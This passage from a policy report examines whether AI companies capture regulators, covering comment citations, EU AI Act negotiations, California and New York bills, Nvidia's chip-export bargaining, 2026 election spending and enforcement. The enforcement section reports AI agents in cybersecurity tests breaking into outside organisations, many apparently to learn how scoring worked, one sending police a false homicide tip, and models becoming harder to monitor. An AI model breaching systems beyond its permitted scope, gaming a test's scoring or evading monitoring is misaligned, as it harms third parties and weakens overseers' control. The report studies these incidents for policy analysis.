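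Companies' comments had fewer citations than those of any other kind of organisation, which is not what one would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence. Among comments of the same length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations.

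About 56% of commenters cited themselves at least once, so businesses were not unusual in doing so. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. But nearly two-thirds of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that their findings give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress. Citations are an imperfect measure of Wagner's idea, because a company that describes its own unpublished test results might cite nothing while giving the regulator information that nobody else has or can check. The study also did not measure whether the comments changed any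 rule, and many of the 40 proposals have not led to a rule.

Studies of other federal rules have reached mixed conclusions about whether comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when an agency mentioned a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court. Counting mentions would therefore overstate the industry's influence.

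### Safety rules as a moat, and safety talk as an excuse

Critics of AI companies suspect that large developers want safety rules because the rules will keep out smaller rivals. A conflicting suspicion is that these developers talk about safety to avoid rules.

The moat argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any developer \$5 million a year. That is 25% of revenue for a company that takes in \$20 million a year, and 0.025% for one that takes in \$20 billion. The large company might welcome the law even if the law did nothing for safety. Dickinson reports that California, in assessing its own privacy law, expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

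How well this applies to AI depends on whom the law covers. For a company with \$500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York, the hypothetical \$5 million would be only 1% of revenue. A licensing system with no exemption for small developers would protect large developers from competition much more effectively.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers have asked for rules that could protect them from competitors. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI developers and set safety standards. Vertesi and colleagues compare this to the railway tycoons who saw that laws they helped write could protect them from newcomers. In 2025, according to Dickinson, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that it described as state-controlled.

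Dean Ball disagrees in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that capture is a risk, but says that the technology industry "has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He offers little support for this, citing only Lina Khan's account of how one company, Amazon, grew by working around existing antitrust law without asking for new rules. His observation also covers decades in which technology executives told Congress that regulation was the enemy of innovation, so it may not predict how companies will behave when their leaders say that their own product could be catastrophic.

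Altman's later conduct is some evidence for Ball's view. Vertesi and colleagues recount that after the change of administration, Altman went along with Trump's order on removing barriers to AI. A company that badly wanted a moat would presumably have kept asking for one. This evidence is not conclusive, because the company might have decided that the request was hopeless.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, presents a scholarly version of the second suspicion. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might publish an impressive set of safety tests and argue that they make a legal requirement unnecessary. Even good tests could serve this purpose. Yew and Judge describe how this can happen but do not show how often it does.

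The news articles in Birhane and colleagues' study give only modest support to either suspicion. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape came second, appearing in 15, and arguments for self-regulation were less common. These are open objections to regulation, mainly on economic grounds, and people can make them without mentioning safety. Companies may argue differently in private.

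Both suspicions can be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. But a critic who holds both has to say what would count against them. If a company that supports a rule is trying to shut out competitors, and a company that opposes it is trying to escape oversight, then nothing a company does could show that it is not trying to capture the regulator. Vertesi and colleagues come close to this position, since they treat both safety talk and requests for regulation as "decoys". But they mainly want people to pay attention to the wealth and connections behind AI companies, and they recommend stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, whatever the companies' motives.

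For misalignment, the second suspicion is more worrying. A moat would probably raise prices and reduce competition, but the rules behind it might still be strict, and a regulator could more easily supervise three developers than thirty. Safety would suffer more if the incumbents' own tests became the standard, because any fault those tests miss would then be legal everywhere. If companies use safety talk to prevent binding rules, the regulator has nothing to enforce.

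### Telling capture from disagreement

A regulator might propose that developers report serious incidents within 24 hours, then allow 15 days in the final rule after developers object that early reports will be inaccurate. Safety campaigners could call this capture, while developers could say that the regulator listened to a good argument. Both sides would agree on the order of events, so it can't settle whether the regulator was captured. Carpenter has argued that a rule's similarity to what the industry requested doesn't settle the question either.

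A better investigation would start with a standard that neither side chose to support its argument, such as the statute's stated purpose or the recommendation of the regulator's technical staff. If the statute was meant to let officials contain an incident before it spreads, 15 days is hard to defend, but the longer deadline may be an improvement if the purpose was to collect reliable statistics.

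The investigator could then check the reason given for the change. If a trial showed that reports made within 24 hours were mostly wrong, the developers had a point, however self-interested they were. But if their own engineers already produced accurate reports within a day and the companies' lobbyists knew it, that would be evidence of intent, which is usually the hardest part of the test to meet.

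Comparing a regulator's decisions can also help show whether it was captured. If it changed several deadlines but relaxed only those the industry cared about, and the evidence for relaxing them was no stronger than for the others, lobbying is the likelier explanation. Rejecting some of the industry's most expensive demands counts against capture, though a shrewd company may ask for more than it expects to get.

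Much of this evidence is not public. Freedom of information requests, which Robert Gorwa and colleagues used in a 2024 study of industry influence, can recover drafts, letters and records of meetings from a government. They don't cover a company's internal messages about what its tests missed. Outsiders generally see those only if an employee leaks them or a court orders the company to hand them over.

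## How firms and governments bargained over AI laws

Outsiders can usually read the successive drafts of a law, though they rarely see a company's internal messages. The drafts show which limits moved, and letters, leaked papers and testimony often show who wanted them moved. A *negotiated boundary* is a legal limit set partly by a judgement of risk and partly by a bargain between governments and powerful firms. A weight limit for lorries, for example, might reflect what engineers know about bridges, what hauliers were prepared to accept, or both, and the number on the sign doesn't show which.

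In bargaining over AI laws, a government can offer a company a lighter duty, a later start date or a licence. The company can offer investment, technical help or public support, and it can threaten to sue, to leave or to fund the government's opponents. The resulting law may still serve the public, since a weak law that a governor signs may do more good than a strong one that she vetoes. The first draft is also an imperfect baseline for judging the final law, because legislators who expect to compromise sometimes ask for more than they need.

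### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models, so the fight over them began late. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with binding duties for every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a model adaptable to many tasks. In November, near the end of negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to focus on applications.

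France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies had argued for regulating uses of AI, not the underlying models, and Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral, campaigned for the same approach. The influence of lobbying is hard to separate from that of industrial policy, because the French government wanted a European rival to the American developers and might have taken this position without any persuasion.

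Parliament refused to give up binding rules, and in December the negotiators settled on two tiers of rules. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright, with some exemptions for openly released models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. In late 2023 that threshold probably covered GPT-4 and very few other models, and it covered none that Mistral had released.

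The three governments therefore failed to make the rules voluntary, but the heaviest duties did not at first apply to the company that France most wanted to protect. The threshold for those duties is a tenth of the one California later chose, and more developers have crossed it as training runs have grown. A negotiated threshold can therefore come to cover more developers without being renegotiated.

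The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are meeting the Act's binding duties. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out that July. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found the code, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. For example, early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider.

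That criticism applies less well to misalignment. The final code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. The others are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

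Companies also bargained over when the rules would take effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission let the duties on general-purpose models begin on time that August, but in November it proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to delay the high-risk duties. The version that passed in 2026 postponed them by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

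Birhane and colleagues say the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the Act. The companies got much of what they asked for on high-risk uses but nothing on general-purpose models. There was also a practical reason for delay, since the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. Legislators postponed some duties but also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The harm was visible, and few companies wanted to defend it in public. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

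### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. Early versions would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred. In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove both provisions. In August he dropped the agency, restricted penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

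Despite these concessions, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed that approach. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

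| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Included | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped, after one draft had delayed them to 2030 |
| Written safety plan | Required | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept |
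| Reports to the state on risks from a developer's internal use of its models | No separate duty | Added |

The table shows a move from controlling releases to requiring information about them. Under SB 1047, a developer with weak evidence that its model was safe might have had to withhold it. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model if its own published safety plan allows it. The new duty on internal use helps control misalignment.

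New York's bargain followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for later ones. Technology companies and their trade groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she initially proposed text much closer to California's. She signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, dropped the ban on risky releases, and moved the start date from 90 days after signature to January 2027.

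Hochul did not get everything she had proposed. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the amendments created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. California's law has no such office. Legislators in both states accepted weaker laws because their governors could otherwise have vetoed the bills. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* still describes the RAISE Act as a relatively strong transparency bill. The act's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, soon found that the compromise had not satisfied the industry.

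### Chips for China

The best-documented bargain is over chip exports, because Congress has made an unusual amount of the negotiation public. Developers train large models on advanced chips, so a government that controls chip exports influences who can build frontier models abroad. American officials restricted chip sales to China to protect national security, without misalignment particularly in mind, but these controls are among the few American rules that constrain developers in China.

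The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. In August 2025, according to Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, Trump asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the sales. They settled on Huang's counteroffer of 15%, but the Chinese government told companies not to use the chip.

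Nvidia next tried to sell China a scaled-down version of Blackwell, then its best line of chips, but officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio blocked the sale. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China* reports that other officials saw the H200, which is less powerful than Blackwell, as a good compromise. One think tank estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Huang met Trump on 3 December, and five days later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received 25%.

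Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from \$90,000 in 2022 to nearly \$5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran \$10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. In October 2025 it also pledged \$25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for \$25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly produced evidence that the donation bought an export decision.

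The administration had its own reasons for the sale. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) explains that some in the White House thought the restrictions had largely failed, because Chinese companies were producing excellent models anyway. They also hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Even if this reasoning was poor, that does not mean it came from Nvidia.

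The formal change came in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for these chips. They would now judge each application on its merits, provided that it met certain conditions:

- The chip's performance had to be below two numerical limits, which the H200 meets.
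- Total shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that banned organisations could not use the chips remotely.

Federal law exempts such export rules from public comment, so the bureau didn't have to collect submissions like those Tran and colleagues studied. But the Commerce Department showed Nvidia draft licence conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed them on to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers, which suggested edits. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then explained the buyers' position on a call with US agencies. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of his testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Some of the companies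 that the conditions were meant to restrain could therefore comment on them, though the American public could not.

Teter also objected on Nvidia's behalf. According to a Semafor investigation relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), the draft would have made sellers vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. Teter called another condition, about identifying cloud customers, a deal-killer. The department replies that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security. The testimony establishes that the Chinese companies had access, but it is unclear whether officials adopted any of their edits.

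Licensing records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and by May the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000, or 26%. Approval rates varied greatly between buyers. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, while Tencent got all 150,000, even though the Pentagon had already listed it as linked to China's military.

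The records show that officials approved 879,000 chips, which they would probably have refused a year earlier, and did not approve another 2.5 million. A critic of the policy can object to the first number and Nvidia to the second, but neither shows how many chips a careful regulator would have allowed.

US approval also did not guarantee sales, because Nvidia still depended on Beijing, which it could not persuade. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had delivered none of the chips, partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. Nvidia later booked \$2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, and then stopped shipping the chips there.

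### Bargaining with Congress

Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. In December 2025 congressional leaders left the Act out of the annual defence bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* calls this a massive lobbying win. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the Act because it would have given them priority.

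The win did not last. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for tighter licensing, despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser. A Senate version entered the next defence bill in July, and in September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get it removed. Lau and colleagues report that by November, amid allegations of chip smuggling, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. That month the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

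A dispute over tracking chips shows how a company can use technical knowledge in such negotiations. In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that it could not meet a proposed requirement to locate its chips after sale. It said this would need entirely new technology, which would be easy to fool, according to former staffers in the Semafor investigation. One former staffer said that a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. In late 2026, as Congress pressed for stricter controls, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were.

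The two systems may differ, and software for cooperative customers is easier to build than a tracker that smugglers can't defeat. But Nvidia's later announcement suggests that some form of tracking was more practical than the company's earlier warnings implied. Legislators had little way to check this themselves, an example of the dependence on company expertise that Guha and colleagues described.

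### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily to influence which legislators were elected, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Published totals of this money measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what companies, executives and investors gave to political groups. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit whose figures appear in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, counts what the groups spent on congressional races. The last two totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After \$110 Million Midterm Fight*.

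| What the figure measures | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to industry-affiliated groups | Over \$180 million | 29 September 2026 |
| Spending by AI super PACs on congressional races | \$43.3 million | June 2026 |
| Spending by Public First | More than \$63 million | After the election |
| Spending by Leading the Future | At least \$54 million | After the election |

The \$180 million comes from two opposing sides. Leading the Future, which wants a light national framework in place of state laws, gets most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, gets its money from Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the \$80 million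 that Public First's main group had raised by then. Campaign Legal Center adds the two sides together because it is concerned about the power of large donors. That concern is reasonable, but the total is little help in judging which policy the money favoured.

Their most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than \$8 million against him and claimed in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork". Groups that favour AI safety spent more than \$19 million on his side. Micah Lasher beat Bores by about 39% to 35%.

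Transformer cautions against crediting Leading the Future with Lasher's win. Lasher already had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least \$10 million to help him. Bores's chances on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the group's attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

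The result still showed other candidates that sponsoring an AI law could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But the campaign against Bores also hurt the industry. OpenAI employees objected to it so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned \$25 million donation, NDTV Profit reports.

### Voters as a third party to the bargain

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these totals. Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that its money worked better, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, a newsletter article by HR NEWS (2026), reports The Intercept's finding that only 5% of what the two networks had spent directly on candidates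 by late October went to contested general-election races.

The industry did badly when it backed a candidate in trouble. Two committees spent \$4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but she lost. Its support didn't guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than \$2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

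The winning candidates Public First backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Democrats took the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and won at least 259 seats in the House. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue.

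AI was only one of several reasons for the result. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Much of the anger about AI concerned data centres, because of worries about electricity bills and land. A legislator could respond by restricting construction without doing anything about misalignment.

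Voters probably have more influence over whether a law exists than over what it contains, as Olson's theory suggests. In all three cases, companies or their allies obtained changes to scope or timing: a second tier of duties in the EU, a later start in New York, and a more powerful chip for China. Legislators can concede such details and still claim to have acted. But the companies' influence was limited even on scope and timing, since the EU's duties on general-purpose models began on schedule and most of the requested chips did not get approval.

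For misalignment, the most important concession was the removal of the bans on risky releases in California and New York. The same companies did not win this concession in Europe, where the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. Their bargaining power evidently depends on the institution they are bargaining with. A governor with a veto and a state industry to protect has more reason to give way than a body that controls access to a market of 450 million people.

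American procedure also helps whoever wants to stop a bill. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of blocking a bill in the House, the same chance in the Senate, and the same again at the president's desk. If the three are independent, the bill becomes law with probability

$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%$$

The company is more likely to lose than win at each stage, yet it defeats the bill about two times in three because supporters have to win every stage. Supporters may give up an audit or a penalty to improve their chances at the next stage. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election results by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto whatever they agree on.

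## Whether enforcement constrains the largest AI firms

Even a bill that wins all of those votes changes little if companies can ignore it without serious consequences. The argument's fifth premise is that enforcement does not bind the largest firms. Testing this premise requires a rule already in force, a large company that may have broken it, and an authority with the power to respond. The closest test came in 2026, when AI agents that companies were testing or training got into other people's computer systems. By early December, neither the European Commission nor the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had announced a fine or an order over the break-ins.

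### The break-ins

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This was the break-in that preceded the AI Kill Switch Act. METR investigated the attack in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. This was another case of reward hacking, but this time the victim was an outside company. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

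On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so some of this probably stayed out of public view for months. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public.

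OpenAI agents later got into US government websites and Australia's Medicare portal; Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions the Medicare incident among several others. In October, Anthropic's models also tried to reach government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations that month.

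### Laws written for human intruders

A person who broke into those systems could go to prison, but computer crime laws generally depend on intent. The main US federal statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Australia's equivalent requires prosecutors to show that the person meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody has shown that an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the agents to attack these organisations. This is the distinction between misuse and misalignment drawn at the start of the report, and it determines which laws are useful here. A developer that kept running agents after learning that they broke into systems would be in a weaker legal position.

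A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the Hugging Face attack violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The case is private litigation rather than regulation.

Australia had no general AI statute. In December 2025 its government had decided to rely mainly on existing law, so the Medicare incident falls under rules on computer crime and privacy. Privacy law puts the main duty of security on whoever holds the records, which gives the operator of a government portal a reason to improve its defences but does little to make a developer contain its agents.

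In the United States, the FTC must rely on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that falsely claimed to have secure testing could be guilty of deception. If a company made no such claim, the FTC would have to show that its practices caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. California's frontier AI law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers.

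The EU AI Act fits the problem of misalignment best because its systemic-risk duties cover loss of control, but it is unclear whether the Act applied at the time.

### Whether the EU Act covers a model under test

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the exemption plainly covers the break-ins. In remarks that Bot Mutiny relays, he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, and adds that the drafters never imagined this problem.

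An anonymous Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce it during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it doesn't show that the legislature granted it. The duties that matter most here are to assess the risk and take precautions, and a developer has to do both before an escape. If, as the official reads it, the Act starts to apply only when the agent gets out, it is hard to say which precaution the developer was legally bound to take beforehand. The Commission could punish a late or incomplete incident report, since that duty comes after the escape, but that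 would do little to make anyone build a more secure test.

The Commission has better arguments. The exemption protects only testing before a model goes on the market. Anadolu Agency names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model as the Anthropic models involved. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on sale in the EU when Anthropic tested it, the exemption would be much harder to claim. The Commission can also cite the Act's preamble, under which developers of systemic-risk models should manage risk throughout a model's life, and the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

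Scannell could reply that a preamble can't override an article and that a voluntary code can't widen the law it interprets. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated exercise doesn't fit that description well. On the text alone, Scannell seems to have the stronger case for a model not yet released, though the Commission probably does for one already on sale.

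The break-ins of April and July also took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although the duties themselves had by then applied for a year. A company could argue that it should not be fined for something it did before the Commission had the power to fine it, but that argument would not apply to the incidents of the autumn.

If the Commission loses on scope, the largest firms will have escaped through a gap in the law rather than defied it. A legislature could close the gap by covering models under development, as the FRONTIER Act would in the United States. The gap matters for misalignment because a developer usually first learns what a model is inclined to do while testing it during development.

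### What the regulators asked

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the Office got its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

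The inquiry became public in October. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on the 14th that the AI Office had sent requests, and Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

Virkkunen's description suggests that the first requests were more general, although press accounts call this an investigation into the break-ins. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered questions about their use of outside experts and their monitoring, and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that specific questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. That was almost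 four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

The European Commission asked the companies good questions in November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. OpenAI had said in September that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

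Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies do send incident reports but don't always know what their own agents are doing. This is a harder problem than concealment, because a regulator can punish a company for hiding an incident but can't use penalties to make it report one it hasn't noticed.

The American inquiry moved at a similar pace. The FTC opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, one day after the White House signed its self-regulation accord with technology companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson later confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

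Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to the source quoted in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). If the FTC means to argue deception, it would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies promised with what they did. The agency also plans to question top executives and seek information from outside organisations, including METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

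Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October under consumer protection laws. They don't need the president's agreement. That could matter because the FTC's chairman also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget considers more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

None of this yet amounts to a penalty, but that does not prove the premise, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months by early December and a careful investigation of 700 agents would take longer. Two of the largest developers did answer a regulator's questions, at least the first time, and the regulator then asked for more. Their replies are some evidence that enforcement constrains them, since a company it did not bind at all would have less reason to reply.

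### When a fine deters

Suppose a company gains $G$ by taking too little care, and an authority imposes a fine $F$ with probability $p$. If the company cares only about money, the fine deters it when

$$pF > G$$

The gain here is not from the break-in, which no developer wants. It is what the company saves by neglecting precautions, for example by releasing a model a month earlier because it didn't stop to build a properly sealed test environment. Take an invented gain of \$500 million. Dividing it by the EU AI Act's maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover for companies this large, gives the break-even chance, above which carelessness no longer pays:

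| Annual turnover | Maximum fine at 3% | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| \$11.6 billion | \$349 million | None (even a certain fine is too small) |
| \$20 billion | \$600 million | 83% |
| \$70 billion | \$2.1 billion | 24% |

If two companies stand to gain the same amount, the same fine is therefore nearly useless against one and fairly serious for the other. In practice, a larger company may also gain more from an early release. If the gain grew in proportion to turnover, the break-even chance would stay at 83% regardless of the company's size.

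Article 101 of the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the *preceding* financial year, which weakens the fine for a company that is growing quickly. A developer with \$20 billion in turnover last year and \$70 billion this year would face a maximum of \$600 million, less than 0.9% of its current revenue. EU competition law has similar wording, which there refers to the year before the decision, not the year before the offence. If the Act is read the same way, a long investigation of a growing company would partly correct the problem by raising the maximum, though the company would also have had longer to profit from the offence.

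The revenue figures that AI companies quote tend to overstate the turnover that counts. They are usually run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and nobody has audited them. If a run rate grows steadily from $R_0$ to $R_1$ over a year, the revenue actually earned in that year is

$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

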